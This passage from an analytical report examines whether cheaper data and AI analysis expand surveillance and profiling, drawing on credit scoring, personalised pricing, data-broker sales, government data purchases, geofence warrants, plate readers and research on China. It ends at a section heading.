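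Credit scoring at this company therefore helped the lender most. Some of the people it rejected were better off without a loan they would have failed to repay, while others missed out on a car they would have paid for. The safest buyers got better cars but no discount. The comparison has no control group, and the economy weakened between the two years, though the results held when the economists adjusted for local unemployment and house prices. The draft found little evidence that scoring narrowed the profit gap between strong and weak dealerships, but the published version, *The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending*, found that it did.

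### The law arrives late

Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970, most of a century after the first credit bureaus and 12 years after the first commercial scorecard. The Act limits who may buy a credit report and for what purposes. Permitted purposes include lending, insurance and hiring. People can see their files and dispute errors, and bureaus must remove most negative information after seven years. A lender that refuses someone because of a report must tell them that. Congress did not give everyone the right to a free annual copy of their report until 2003.

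The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 made it illegal for lenders to discriminate by sex or marital status, and Congress added race, religion, national origin and age two years later. Under the rules that followed, a scorecard can use age only in restricted ways and can't use the other traits at all. The ban applies even when a trait predicts repayment. Durand had found that women repaid more reliably than men, but lenders can't score women higher for that reason.

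The Act also made its own effects hard to measure, because lenders generally may not record an applicant's race outside mortgages. Nobody could compare scores with race on a national scale until the Federal Reserve did so, 49 years after Fair and Isaac's first commercial scoring system.

Still, under the two laws, an applicant who is refused credit learns that a judgment took place and can challenge the facts behind it. The claimants on the benefits office's list would have neither protection. Both depend on the applicant noticing the decision, and a person who never receives a preapproved offer doesn't know that a lender passed them over.

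### Prices for one customer

The lender charges Carla more than Ana because lending to Carla is likely to cost more. A shop can also use data to guess how much each customer is willing to pay and set prices to match, even if every customer costs the same to serve. Critics call this surveillance pricing. Setting prices this way used to require haggling, in which a salesman spent time judging what each customer would pay.

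In January 2025 the FTC's staff published early findings from documents that the agency had demanded from companies selling pricing software and advice. The staff described tools that could use a shopper's location, browsing history, mouse movements and abandoned shopping baskets to choose prices, discounts or the order in which products appear. The companies had at least 250 clients. To protect trade secrets, the staff illustrated the practice with hypothetical cases, such as a new parent who sees more expensive baby thermometers first. The findings show that sellers can buy these tools, but not how many shoppers pay more because of them.

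It is hard to tell from outside whether a company uses personal data to set individual prices. In December 2025 the magazine publisher Consumer Reports and the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative reported that volunteers ordering the same groceries through the delivery company Instacart saw different prices on about three-quarters of the items. Instacart said the prices came from random tests and did not depend on personal data, and it soon ended the tests. A shopper who sees only their own price can't tell a random price from a tailored one.

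Since November 2025, New York has required a business that sets a price this way to post the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". Retailers had sued, claiming that the notice violated their freedom of speech, but a federal judge dismissed the case. The law doesn't restrict the price itself. It also doesn't require the seller to reveal which data it used or what anybody else paid, so a shopper learns much less than an applicant who is refused credit.

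The economists Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra ran the best-known field test, published as *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* in 2023. They worked with ZipRecruiter, a website where employers pay to advertise jobs, which was charging new business customers $99 a month. They quoted customers random prices between $19 and $399. They then used customers' registration answers to estimate how different kinds of business responded to price, and tested individual prices on a new group.

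They estimated that the best single price would raise profit by 55% over the $99 price, and that individual prices would add another 19%. With individual prices, more than 60% of customers would pay less than under the best single price, but customers as a whole would be worse off because those paying more would lose more than the others gained. In simulations, giving the seller more data did not steadily help or harm customers.

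Those results are the main support for the claim that individual prices help poorer buyers. For example, a seller might have a product that costs nothing to supply, which 40 customers would buy for up to $100 and 60 would buy for up to $30. The best single price is $100, which brings in $4,000, but the 60 don't buy. A seller that could tell the groups apart would offer the 60 a price of $25, and they would gain without anyone else losing.

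The gain disappears if the poorer group has 70 people who would each pay up to $50 and the other group has 30. The best single price is then $50, at which everybody buys and the seller takes in $5,000. With individual prices, the 30 pay up to $100 and the 70 get no discount, so the seller takes all the benefit. Whether poorer people gain therefore depends on whether the single price shut them out.

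Opponents also reply that willingness to pay is a poor measure of wealth. A parent with a feverish baby will pay more for a thermometer, and somebody without a car may accept whatever the nearest shop charges. A seller that predicts willingness to pay will identify both. The ZipRecruiter study also favours individual prices by comparing them with the best single price, which was well above the $99 the company had been charging. Its customers were businesses, so the study can't show what would happen to poor households.

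I would expect the effect to vary by market, but competition matters more than either side tends to admit. 

When a shopper can compare three rivals' prices in a minute, competition limits what each can charge, however much the sellers know about the shopper. A seller without close rivals doesn't face that limit.

### How far lending resembles AI

Credit scoring had the cost structure that the argument about AI assumes, with a large fixed cost and almost no cost for each extra person. The Federal Reserve noted that scoring a few million cases costs a lender little more than scoring a few hundred. Lenders responded by assessing applicants they did not know and varying prices between them, and other businesses used the scores for decisions they were not designed for. Laws followed later, and good evidence on who was affected came after that.

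A scorecard predicts only one outcome. To predict another, such as who will break a lease, a company needs a new sample of people whose outcomes are known. If each scorecard costs $500,000 to build, predicting ten new outcomes for 1,000 people would cost $5 million, or $5,000 a person. If it costs 50 cents per question to have a language model read a person's file, the same work would cost $5 a person. Credit scoring made it cheap to answer common questions about millions of people, and language models extend this to unusual questions about small groups. That is a larger change than another cut in the price of a credit decision would be.

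The data differ as well. Credit bureaus record debts, payments, bankruptcies and little else, and the law bars lenders from considering certain traits. *The age of spying* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) describes a working paper in which researchers guessed the personality traits of almost 100,000 business school graduates from their photographs. A lender that did this would risk violating the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, since a face can reveal sex, race and age. Credit laws would mostly not apply to someone who did it to decide whom to watch or persuade, because that is not a credit decision.

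Lenders also find out within two years whether a borrower paid, and they lose money if too many don't, so they have reason to test and rebuild their scores. An employer who asks a model which applicants seem disloyal, or an official who asks which residents sympathise with a protest, may never learn whether the answers were right. But even lenders don't find out when they wrongly refuse an applicant, because that person never gets the chance to repay. Durand raised this problem with the samples in 1941.

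## Data brokers and government purchases of personal data

Lenders could not score strangers until credit bureaus sold them cheap records on almost everyone. Credit bureaus are one kind of data broker, a company that collects personal data from many sources and sells it to buyers who have no dealings with those people. Other data brokers operate under much weaker rules than credit reporting, and their customers include motorcycle dealers and the Defense Department.

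### How a broker builds a record

Brokers copy public records, pay companies for data on their customers, and put code into phone apps that sends back data on the users. The FTC (2014) studied nine brokers and found that they also drew on warranty registrations, magazine subscriptions and social media, largely without people's knowledge. One of them held 700 billion pieces of data, equivalent to more than 2,000 for every American. Seven of the nine had shared data with another broker in the study, so someone who found a mistake in one company's file would struggle to trace its source.

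A broker combines its sources by looking for details that two records share. Suppose a warranty card gives a name, a home address and an email address, and a pharmacy's loyalty scheme lists the same email address with two years of purchases. Matching the email addresses links the purchases to the name and the home. Phone location data often come without a name, but the place where a phone spends most nights is probably its owner's home, and property records may show who lives there.

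Data brokers make inferences about the people in their files. The FTC found marketing categories such as "Rural Everlasting", for single people over 66 with little education or wealth, and others related to pregnancy, diabetes and high cholesterol. It warned that a label created for one purpose can be used for another. For example, a motorcycle dealer might offer discounts to people in a "Biker Enthusiasts" category, while an insurer might treat them as risky.

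Nearly all of a data broker's costs come before the first sale. Suppose a broker spends $50 million a year to keep records on 250 million adults, or 20 cents each. A single customer would have to pay the full 20 cents per record to cover that cost, but if 100 customers each bought the full set, they would need to pay only a fifth of a cent per record, because copying a record costs almost nothing and the broker still has it afterwards. In the formula F + n × c, the broker pays the fixed cost F, so a buyer who wants records on only 5,000 people doesn't have to build a database of millions.

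### What a record costs

For *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel*, Sherman, Barton and colleagues (2023) at Duke University tried to buy data on soldiers, sailors and veterans. They contacted 12 brokers and bought from three, first through a US web domain and then through a .asia domain with an internet connection in Singapore. Every record included a name and contact details.

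| Seller and buyer's domain | What else each record contained | Records | Price each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker 3, US | Branch of service | 5,000 | 20 cents |
| Broker 3, US | Nothing; these were friends and relatives | 5,000 | 20 cents |
| Broker 3, US | 15 health conditions | 15,000 | 22 cents |
| Broker 4, US | Nothing | 5,000 | 12.5 cents |
| Broker 6, US | Politics, religion, income, credit rating and more | 4,951 | 21.3 cents |
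| Broker 3, .asia | Nothing | 5,000 | 32 cents |
| Broker 4, .asia | Age, marital status, interest in gambling and more | 5,000 | 12 cents |
| Broker 6, .asia | Religion, net worth, children's ages and more | 5,048 | 25 cents |

The eight purchases totaled 49,999 records and cost about $10,400. SC Magazine's *Online sale of US military personnel data prevalent* describes them as records of nearly 50,000 service members, but a tenth of the records were of friends and relatives and some were of veterans.

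The price hardly depended on how much a record revealed. Broker 4 charged 12.5 cents for contact details alone and 12 cents for a record that also covered the person's home, marriage and interests. At Broker 3, a list of 15 health conditions added about 2 cents. One would expect this if the broker had already paid to collect everything and charged whatever the buyer would accept. Quantity mattered more, since other brokers advertised military records for as little as one cent each in much larger orders. At that price, records on all of the roughly 1.3 million Americans on active duty would cost about $13,000.

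These prices don't account for errors. If a fifth of the records were wrong, then at 20 cents a record each correct one would cost 25 cents, and the buyer wouldn't know which ones to trust. An advertiser can tolerate such errors more easily than an agency that makes arrests.

Cheap records gave small buyers access to personal data that only large organisations used to have. A small fraud ring could buy a list of service members with poor credit ratings and an interest in gambling, which it could never have compiled itself. The brokers did little to keep such customers out. Broker 4 told the Duke team that it would verify their identity unless they paid by wire transfer, so they paid by wire and the broker did not check. Two others refused to sell because the team had no website and was not a "verified" company, and one location broker would not sell data around military sites. But several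 brokers were more concerned with keeping the purchase confidential than with how the buyer would use the data.

### What agencies buy

Intelligence agencies call data that anyone can buy "commercially available information". The Defense Department has acknowledged that it buys such data but has not said how much. Most of the public evidence comes from journalists and members of Congress, and Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* collects the main cases. In 2020 Motherboard reported that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide, and from other apps with millions of American users. The next year the New York Times reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency received location data from smartphones, including some in the United States. Several branches of the military have reportedly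 bought access to a database of global internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day. The database includes some people's browsing history and the contents of some of their messages.

These reports show that the military could look up a great many Americans, but they don't show how many it looked up. The app's 98 million downloads came from all over the world, and an agency with access to the data may have searched only for particular places or phones.

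Police agencies also buy personal data. FBI director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau buys information on Americans from brokers and plans to continue. *25 Years of Mass Surveillance Is Enough* (Schneier and Cohn, 2026) reports that local sheriffs and immigration agents also rely on phone location data and on licence plate readers run by private companies. Schneier and Cohn complain that nobody has properly studied whether any of this makes people safer. Flock, which sells plate readers, treats a police hit in its database as a solved crime.

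A government agency with the budget can buy personal data without a judge's approval, and a purchase usually includes data on thousands of people whom nobody suspects of wrongdoing. After Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that the National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, Congress limited and later ended that programme. Just Security argues that agencies now buy far more than the programme collected, including financial transactions, browsing histories and social media posts.

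### Compelling and buying after *Chatrie*

The government argues that the warrant rule in *Carpenter* applies when an agency compels a company to hand over records, not when the company sells them. The position has some logic, since police don't need a warrant to hear from a witness who volunteers information, and a company that sells its records is also acting willingly. It would also be odd if a foreign government or a fraud ring could buy records that the FBI could not.

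Critics answer that the privacy at stake belongs to the person who carries the phone, so the company's willingness to sell should not matter. *Chatrie*, which held that police search a person when they obtain even two hours of location history from Google, supports this argument more than *Carpenter* did. According to the official summary, the Supreme Court decided that people who do ordinary things on their phones have not shared data that "can be freely passed on to the government". A broker that sells data to a government agency passes it on in this way.

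Kagan's wording helps both sides of the dispute over whether buying data counts as a search. She writes in one sentence that police conducted a search when they "gained access" to the data, which a buyer also does. In the next, she writes that police intrude on someone's privacy "when they demand the information", which a buyer does not do. The case involved a warrant, so the justices did not need to choose between these readings. Gorsuch's view that the location record was Chatrie's own property might help critics of government purchases more, since a company can't sell what it doesn't own, but many apps ask users to agree that the company may sell their data.

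Civil liberties groups drew different conclusions from *Chatrie* in CyberScoop's coverage. The Center for Democracy and Technology welcomed the ruling, saying the Court had "slammed that door shut" on police who treat phone data as theirs to take. Don Bell, of The Constitution Project, thought Congress still needed to ban buying the data without a warrant. Bell's reading seems safer. The reasoning in *Chatrie* supports critics of these purchases, at least for location data, but agencies can keep buying until a court applies it to a purchase.

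That could take years, because people can't challenge a purchase they don't know about. Chatrie could contest the search because police had applied for a warrant and prosecutors used the results. An agency that buys data may use it only to pick a suspect, and then build its case from other evidence.

### Bills to close the gap

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop federal agencies, including the Defense Department, from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. It passed the House in 2024 with votes from both parties, but the Senate never took it up.

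The Government Surveillance Reform Act would ban the federal government from buying Americans' data from brokers, according to Rep. Lofgren's office. ModernAction's *Officially* lists the bill as in the Senate Judiciary Committee with no vote scheduled. The SAFE Act, a rival proposal from Senators Dick Durbin and Mike Lee, also deals with brokers. POGO's *FISA Reform Needs to Happen Now* blames the stalemate on congressional leaders who won't allow votes on reform.

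Reformers have tied the purchase ban to Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the NSA collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants, including their messages to and from Americans. Section 702 expires unless Congress renews it, which gives reformers bargaining power, though the law does not deal with data brokers. The Government Surveillance Reform Act would renew it until April 2030 and require warrants to search the collected communications for Americans' data. A similar warrant requirement failed in the House in 2024 on a 212–212 tie.

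Section 702 expired in June 2026, but *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that existing court orders let the agencies keep collecting until 17 March 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, which improved the prospects for reform. Supporters of the old law want to renew it before the new members arrive, and Senator Mike Rounds proposed attaching the renewal to the annual defence bill. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, predicted "a very different 702" if Congress waits until 2027 (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). If Rounds succeeds, supporters of a ban on government purchases of personal data will lose their best chance to bargain for it.

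Agencies largely decide for themselves how carefully to treat the data they buy. A 2024 policy requires intelligence agencies to take extra care with "sensitive" commercial data but doesn't name location data as sensitive. Under the policy, each agency judges whether a dataset holds a "substantial" volume of Americans' identifying information, or more than a trivial volume of data on Americans' patterns of life. In June 2026 the Trump administration withdrew the Biden administration's rules on using AI in national security. The replacement includes a promise to respect civil liberties but leaves the details to a later framework.

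California's Delete Act, passed in 2023, lets residents tell every registered broker to delete their data with a single request. It requires brokers to comply from August 2026, but it can't recover copies they have already sold. In 2025 Montana became the first state to restrict police purchases directly, by barring agencies from buying certain data that they would need a warrant to compel. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 bans the sale of bulk sensitive data to buyers tied to China, Russia and four other countries. The ban covers any quantity of data marketed as being about US military or other government staff. But in May 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped a proposal to bring many more brokers under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which would have given people some of the rights they already have over their credit reports.

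### Was access or analysis the tighter limit?

Before data brokers, much of the work of surveillance was gathering the data. During the Vietnam War, the US Army used some 1,500 agents to watch and infiltrate civil rights, anti-war and women's groups, and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, or about 67 per agent. At 20 cents each, 100,000 broker records would cost $20,000, although they wouldn't include what anyone had said at a meeting.

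For simple records like those the Duke team bought, getting the data was harder than analyzing it. Anyone with a spreadsheet could sort 5,000 people by religion or credit rating, and lenders had been scoring such facts by computer for decades. Once brokers sold the records for pennies, little cost remained to cut, so language models add little to this kind of work.

Browsing histories, messages and months of movements are much harder to analyse. The internet traffic database gains 100 billion records a day. At one second per record, reviewing a day's records would take about 3.5 million analysts working eight-hour days, which is the same order of magnitude as the eight million analysts in the estimate that Dean Ball recalled. At 20 tokens per record, a model priced at 10 cents per million tokens could read the same records for $200,000 a day, or $73 million a year. The Defense Department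 could afford that, and it could reduce the cost by first using ordinary software to filter out most of the traffic.

Agencies could use the data they held without reading all of it. Before language models, software such as Palantir's linked databases by matching names or phone numbers, so an analyst could start with a person and find their contacts and routines. According to Just Security, language models can also connect records that share no identifier, using the style and substance of what someone wrote, and can start from a characteristic and look for everyone who has it. An official could, for example, search a dataset for people likely to join a protest against immigration raids. So before these models, when an agency already held the data, its searches for people nobody had yet named were limited mainly by analysis.

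As analysis has become cheaper, data has become a larger share of the cost for buyers who start with none. When an analyst spent $200 of time on each person, a 20-cent record was about a thousandth of the total. If a model does the work for 50 cents, the record is more than a quarter of the total, and if a cheaper model does it for one cent, the record is about 95%. At that point even free AI would save only one more cent per person, so any larger saving would have to come from cheaper data, which bulk buyers can get for one cent a record. An agency that already owns the data pays almost nothing for the data or the analysis, so its main expense is likely to be checking the results.

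Police still need access to data, however little it costs to analyse. They served Google with 982 geofence warrants for location data in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, but those warrants became useless in July 2025, when Google stopped holding the records itself. Brokers can still sell the locations that other apps share. A ban on government purchases would cut off much of this supply to the agencies it covers, but would not by itself stop them from running new models on data they have already bought.

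## What governments did when surveillance became cheaper

The argument about falling costs assumes that agencies will examine more people as each examination gets cheaper. The hypothetical benefits office did so because it cared only about the money it could recover, but real agencies are also influenced by rules, habits and critics. American police have adopted several cheap ways to learn where people have been, and the companies that hold the data have counted some of the police requests for it.

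### Geofence warrants

Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016. It received 982 in 2018, 8,396 in 2019 and 11,554 in 2020, according to Criminal Legal News. Geofence warrants came to make up more than a quarter of all the warrants Google received in the United States, according to The Markup's *Thousands of Geofence Warrants Appear to Be Missing from a California DOJ* (2021).

The number of warrants asking Google to list the phones near a crime scene rose more than eightfold in 2019 and by 38% in 2020. The work of getting each warrant did not fall eightfold in 2019, because detectives still had to write an application and persuade a judge. Police saved the most work when they learned that Google could provide these lists, and the number of warrants climbed as word spread. Useful new tools spread this way even when the work of using them stays the same. Crime did not rise eightfold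 either, though a surge in murders in 2020 may explain some of that year's increase.

The Markup reported that Google's data were more precise and extensive than the phone companies', which may be another reason police wanted them. But in a brief to the Supreme Court, Orin Kerr (2026) suggested that these warrants rarely worked, because the culprit's phone had to have Google's Location History switched on. Richard Salgado, who helped write Google's policy on the warrants, told Kerr that they were little more than "investigative lottery tickets". Kerr admitted that none of this was in the court record, and it suited the brief's argument that the service had not transformed policing.

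If Kerr and Salgado are right, the low cost of the warrants explains their use better than how well they work. A small chance of catching a robber is worth an afternoon of paperwork, but it isn't worth having five officers follow someone for a month.

Google's later resistance gives a better clue about how police responded when getting data took more work. Google (2026) told the justices that it had objected to more than 3,000 geofence warrants since 2022, usually by sending the police a letter that explained its constitutional concerns and refused to comply with the warrant as written. In more than 2,500 cases, or about five in six, the police never replied, though a reply might have taken a few hours. But Google objected only to warrants that it considered too broad, so some officers may have expected to lose in court. Others may have solved the case by then.

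The number of warrants is also a poor guide to how many people they covered. The warrant in *Chatrie* produced data on 19 people at its first stage. Another, in Albuquerque, would have covered more than 3,000, including over a thousand at a funeral service. The main suspect wasn't among them because he had never turned Location History on, and police withdrew the warrant after Google went to court. If every warrant in 2020 had covered 19 people, the total would have been about 220,000. At 3,000 people each, it would have been about 35 million, with many people counted more than once.

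Google stopped holding these records in July 2025. Resch's *Beyond Geofence Warrants* reports that police interest has shifted to tower dumps, in which a phone company lists every phone that connected to a tower. Phone company data are less precise, so police seem to have wanted a list of people near the scene even when they could no longer get the most precise one.

### Sprint's website for police

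In 2009 the security researcher Chris Soghoian recorded a talk by Paul Taylor, Sprint's manager of electronic surveillance, at a closed conference for phone companies and police. Taylor said that Sprint had set up a website where police could look up a customer's GPS position. The site had handled more than 8 million requests in about 13 months, far more than Taylor's team could have handled by hand. EFF, a digital rights group, published Taylor's remarks, including his comment that police loved the tool because it was "extremely inexpensive to operate and easy".

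The 8 million figure is less clear evidence than it seems that labour costs had held back demand. Sprint replied that these were individual "pings", or single readings of a phone's position, and that one investigation could produce thousands of them. Consumerist's *Sprint Served Customer GPS Data To Cops Over 8 Million Times* (2009) added Sprint's statement that the number of people involved was in the thousands. If it was 4,000, police checked each phone 2,000 times on average, or once every 20 minutes for four weeks.

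So the website let police watch a few people much more closely, while nearly all of Sprint's tens of millions of customers went unwatched. Police may also have tracked more people than before, but neither Taylor nor Sprint said how many people police had tracked before the website opened.

The website appealed to police because of its price and because, as Consumerist noted, they could use it without showing a judge probable cause, the standard for a warrant. Skipping that step saves an officer time and avoids the risk that a judge will refuse, so we can't attribute all 8 million pings to automation.

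### Licence-plate readers

New technology explains less of the growth in licence-plate readers, cameras that photograph every passing car and record its plate number and the time and place. British engineers developed them in the 1970s, and American police had used them for years before they became common. Flock Safety, founded in 2017, is now the leading seller. Seets (2026), in *What We Know*, uses a map maintained by volunteers to put the number of Flock cameras in the United States at more than 100,000. Axios (2026) used another public map to count about 140,000 plate readers of all makes, including more than 4,000 in the county around Houston. More than 5,000 law enforcement agencies have contracts with Flock (Michigan Public, 2026).

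Flock's customers can share data, so a police department that pays for a few cameras may be able to search those of thousands of other departments. Each new customer makes the network more useful to the others even if the price stays the same. Flock also promotes its product hard. It estimates that its cameras helped with more than a million investigations in 2025, and EFF says the company often writes the talking points police use to defend them. Some of the growth in use therefore comes from a better product and a good sales force.

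EFF obtained logs of more than 12 million searches that over 3,900 agencies ran between December 2024 and October 2025, or about nine a day per agency. The logs include the reason the officer typed in for each search, which makes them the best available evidence of what police do when one more search costs almost nothing.

Police often used the network for small matters. At Buford City Schools in Georgia, which has about 6,000 pupils, school police ran more than 375 searches in 15 months to check whether families lived in the district. These made up over half of all their plate searches, and some covered more than 5,800 networks across the country. EFF also found 26 agencies that had searched because of noise complaints, and several that seemed to be checking job applicants. At Bankston and Soltani's prices, following one family's car for four weeks would have cost $184,800, which no school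 district would pay to check where a pupil lives.

The benefits office behaved this way when the price fell below $20. EFF instead says police search so freely because they don't need a warrant. The two explanations are hard to separate because getting a warrant takes time, which makes a search more expensive. A judge would also refuse to issue a warrant over loud music, however little the search cost.

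The Buford searches are also evidence against the stronger claim that cheap tools lead agencies to examine everyone. School police ran one residency search for every 16 pupils. They could have looked up every family in the district for little more than the officers' time, but they didn't. Perhaps they acted only on tips, or had no list of every family's plates. A program that read enrolment forms and ran the searches by itself would overcome the lack of a list, but not a practice of acting only on tips.

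Other searches are more troubling. Agencies logged hundreds of searches connected with protests in 2025, and Tulsa's police ran at least 38 of them. Delaware State Police ran nine searches in March 2025 in connection with an animal-rights group. EFF found that more than 80 agencies used stereotyped terms for Romani people in their searches, often without naming a crime. Seets also mentions investigations into officers who used the cameras for stalking. An officer could rarely afford to have an ex-partner followed, but cheap searches give this kind of power to people who have a login and a personal motive.

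Flock Safety's *Does Flock Enable Mass Surveillance* responds that such cases are a small fraction of millions of searches, that most data are never looked at, and that customers delete them on a schedule. The fraction is small, since a few hundred protest searches are less than 0.01 percent of 12 million. But when an officer types only "investigation" as the reason for a search, there is no way to tell whether it was proper. Flock also denies that its cameras can track vehicles, because each one takes a picture at a single moment. That is true of one camera, but Seets notes that a network of them, with the right software, can reconstruct a car's movements over days or weeks.

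Use of the cameras can also fall without a change in price. Some cities have dropped Flock because residents feared mass surveillance or thought local data were helping federal deportations. In Congress, the Republican Josh Hawley wants to regulate plate readers more tightly, and Democrats including Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed banning Flock's. In The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026), its reporter Sam Biddle said the opposition comes from across the political spectrum.

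### How to isolate the effect of price

Each time one of these tools became cheaper, something else changed as well. To isolate the effect of price, a researcher would need the price to change for some agencies and not others, for reasons unrelated to crime or to how much the agencies wanted the data.

The fees that phone companies used to charge police for location data come close to a clean test of whether price affects how many people police track, because police can't choose which company a suspect uses. By Bankston and Soltani's figures, T-Mobile charged far more than Sprint for the same month of locations. If price matters much, police should have tracked a much smaller share of T-Mobile's customers than of Sprint's, after adjusting for differences in the kinds of people who used each company. To check this, the companies would have to publish the number of people tracked, because the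 number of pings also depends on how closely police watched each person.

A similar test could work for language models. Suppose a state gave a model to half of its benefits offices, chosen at random, and left their records, budgets and legal powers alone. Researchers could then count how many claimants each office examined before and after. They should also track where the savings went, because an office might cut its staff instead of examining more claimants. Knowing how many of the extra examinations found anything would also help. If the extra cases were worth much less than the old ones, as a school residency check is worth less than a murder inquiry, that would be strong evidence that cost had protected people from examination.

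### Evidence from authoritarian states

The effect of cheaper surveillance might be easier to see under authoritarian governments, which courts and voters restrain much less than democratic ones. Most of the careful research concerns China.

In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, the political scientist Xu Xu (2021) argues that a dictator who can't tell opponents from supporters has to keep everyone content by providing public services, which also benefit the opponents. Surveillance identifies the opponents, so the dictator can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. Xu tested this with the Golden Shield, a national project that gave Chinese police digital surveillance systems. Counties received the systems at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties that had them with changes over the same period in counties that did not.

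After a county adopted the system, its government arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods. It also spent more on public security, even though opponents had become easier to find. The benefits office also spent more when it had a model judge everyone and a caseworker confirm one result in ten, because it was examining so many more people.

Xu's comparison is valid only if the counties would have changed in the same way without the systems. If officials installed the systems earlier in counties where they expected trouble, some of the extra arrests would have happened anyway. Arrests of activists are also hard to count because the government hides many of them. The study measures the arrival of a system, not its price, so it can't show how much of the effect came from lower costs and how much from police being able to do new things.

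In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman matched records of Chinese government purchases of facial recognition with news reports of local unrest. Places with more unrest went on to buy more facial recognition, and those that bought more had less unrest later. To separate unrest from other causes of the purchases, the economists used the weather, since people are less likely to protest in the rain.

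Local police bought more facial recognition because they feared protests, while police in neighbouring areas could presumably have bought it at similar prices. This is evidence against the claim that price drives use. A cheaper system makes the purchase easier, but the demand came from politics. Purchase records don't show how police used the cameras, and the news reports probably miss some unrest, especially where officials suppress the news.

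In *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (2021), the political scientists Tiberiu Dragu and Yonatan Lupu used a mathematical model instead of data. In the model, a government decides how much effort to put into stopping an opposition group from organising, for example by spying on its members or detaining them, and the opposition decides how hard to try to organise. When technology makes prevention easier, the government does more of it and is more likely to succeed.

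In Dragu and Lupu's model, repression could increase while visible violence falls, because fewer protests reach the street. Someone who counted only shootings and beatings at demonstrations might think the government had become less repressive. But this result depends on the model's assumptions, including that the government acts as one rational planner. A real security service might exaggerate threats to protect its budget, or hide its mistakes from the ruler. The model is useful for working out what to look for, but not for estimating how large the effect is.

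All three works suggest that better surveillance leads to more targeted repression. They are weaker evidence that a fall in price alone would have this effect, and weaker still about governments that can lose an election or a lawsuit.

### The call-records programme

The US government has also dropped a surveillance programme that cost little per record. In 2015 Congress replaced the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records with a narrower programme. Phone companies kept the records, and the agency could request those of a target's contacts and of those contacts' contacts. The records listed phone numbers, call times and durations, but not what anyone said.

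In 2020 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported that the new programme had cost about $100 million over four years and contributed to 15 intelligence reports. Only two of the reports contained information that the FBI didn't already have, and one of those led to an investigation. By the intelligence agencies' counts, the programme collected more than a billion records from 2016 to 2018. It therefore cost less than 10 cents per record and about $50 million per report that gave the FBI new information.

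The NSA had already stopped the programme in 2019. Phone companies had sent the agency records it had no right to receive, and it judged that the intelligence wasn't worth the cost and legal trouble. So an agency with a large budget and a strong interest in surveillance gave up a cheap method because the results were poor. The expected-value rule allows for this, since even a cheap method isn't worth using if the records are worth less than they cost.

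James Ball reported on Snowden's documents for the Guardian. In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (2026), he writes that the NSA spent billions of dollars on mass collection and could show Congress only one success, a case involving an $8,500 donation to the Somali militant group al-Shabab. In his view, the agency could collect far more than it could analyse, and AI now closes that gap.

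That is plausible for messages and browsing histories, which a language model can read. It is less plausible for call records, because they contained no words to interpret and ordinary software could already work out who had called whom. Cheaper analysis would make a programme like this useful only if a model could combine the call records with much richer data about the same people.

### What agencies do with AI now

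Agencies rarely publish what their staff do with AI, so outsiders have to infer it from admissions, contracts, logs and leaks. Some of these are better evidence than others. A contract shows only that an agency can use a system, and an official's speech may leave out everything controversial.

Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, examines British intelligence. The firmest evidence comes from the heads of the CIA and MI6, who said in 2024 that their staff used AI to summarise, generate ideas and find important information in large quantities of data. This confirms that the agencies used AI for some kind of analysis, but not that they analysed data about individuals rather than, for example, foreign newspapers.

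British purchases are less informative. In July 2025 the government gave its National Security Strategic Investment Fund another £330 million over four years, for technologies that may include AI. The Financial Times reported in 2021 that Amazon would host data for the intelligence agencies. Privacy International concludes that the agencies' AI can "likely" analyse sentiment, map relationships and predict people's movements. This is a reasonable guess about the tools' capabilities, and staff may well use them in these ways, but it isn't a record of anyone doing so.

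Local police departments' plate-reader logs show searches by the US Border Patrol. Phil Neff, a researcher at the University of Washington, told Kaste (2025) that there had been hundreds and perhaps thousands of these searches over one summer, some with reasons as vague as "targeting". Neff's colleagues obtained records from 31 Washington state police agencies for *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (University of Washington Center for Human Rights, 2025), which reports that the Border Patrol could access data from departments that had never authorised this. The agency's use of automatic plate readers is confirmed, but the logs don't show whether an AI model helped choose the plates or what happened to the drivers.

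ICE uses software from Palantir to track and round up immigrants, according to The Intercept. Palantir's software is older than language models, so its use alone doesn't show that language models now do the analysis. Ball describes a hypothetical scenario in which federal agencies use existing AI technology to unmask the organisers of a protest, infiltrate their group chats and prepare mass arrests.

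*Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, by Barez, Friend and colleagues, collects other researchers' accounts of many computer systems that governments have used to try to judge whole populations. In Xinjiang, Chinese police combined data from cameras, Wi-Fi and checkpoints to flag people as risky. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to score people for welfare fraud. These systems relied on older software, which shows that governments were already willing to examine large groups before language models could read a file. Barez and colleagues take no position on whether machine learning is a main cause of the wider turn towards authoritarian rule.

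The US programme "Catch and Revoke" is the reported case that best fits the argument about falling costs. In March 2025 Reuters, citing Axios, reported that the US government would use AI to find foreign students who seemed to support Hamas and cancel their visas. Privacy International describes the programme as a review of student visa holders' social media accounts. The United States had more than a million international students. Reading each one's posts for four hours at the caseworker's $50 an hour would have cost over $200 million, while using a model at 50 cents a student would have cost little more than $500,000. At the higher price, officials would probably have read only the accounts of students whom somebody had reported. The evidence for the programme consists of press reports, which do not establish how many accounts a model read or how many of its results an official checked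 before a student lost a visa.

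## What stays costly: errors, enforcement and human cooperation

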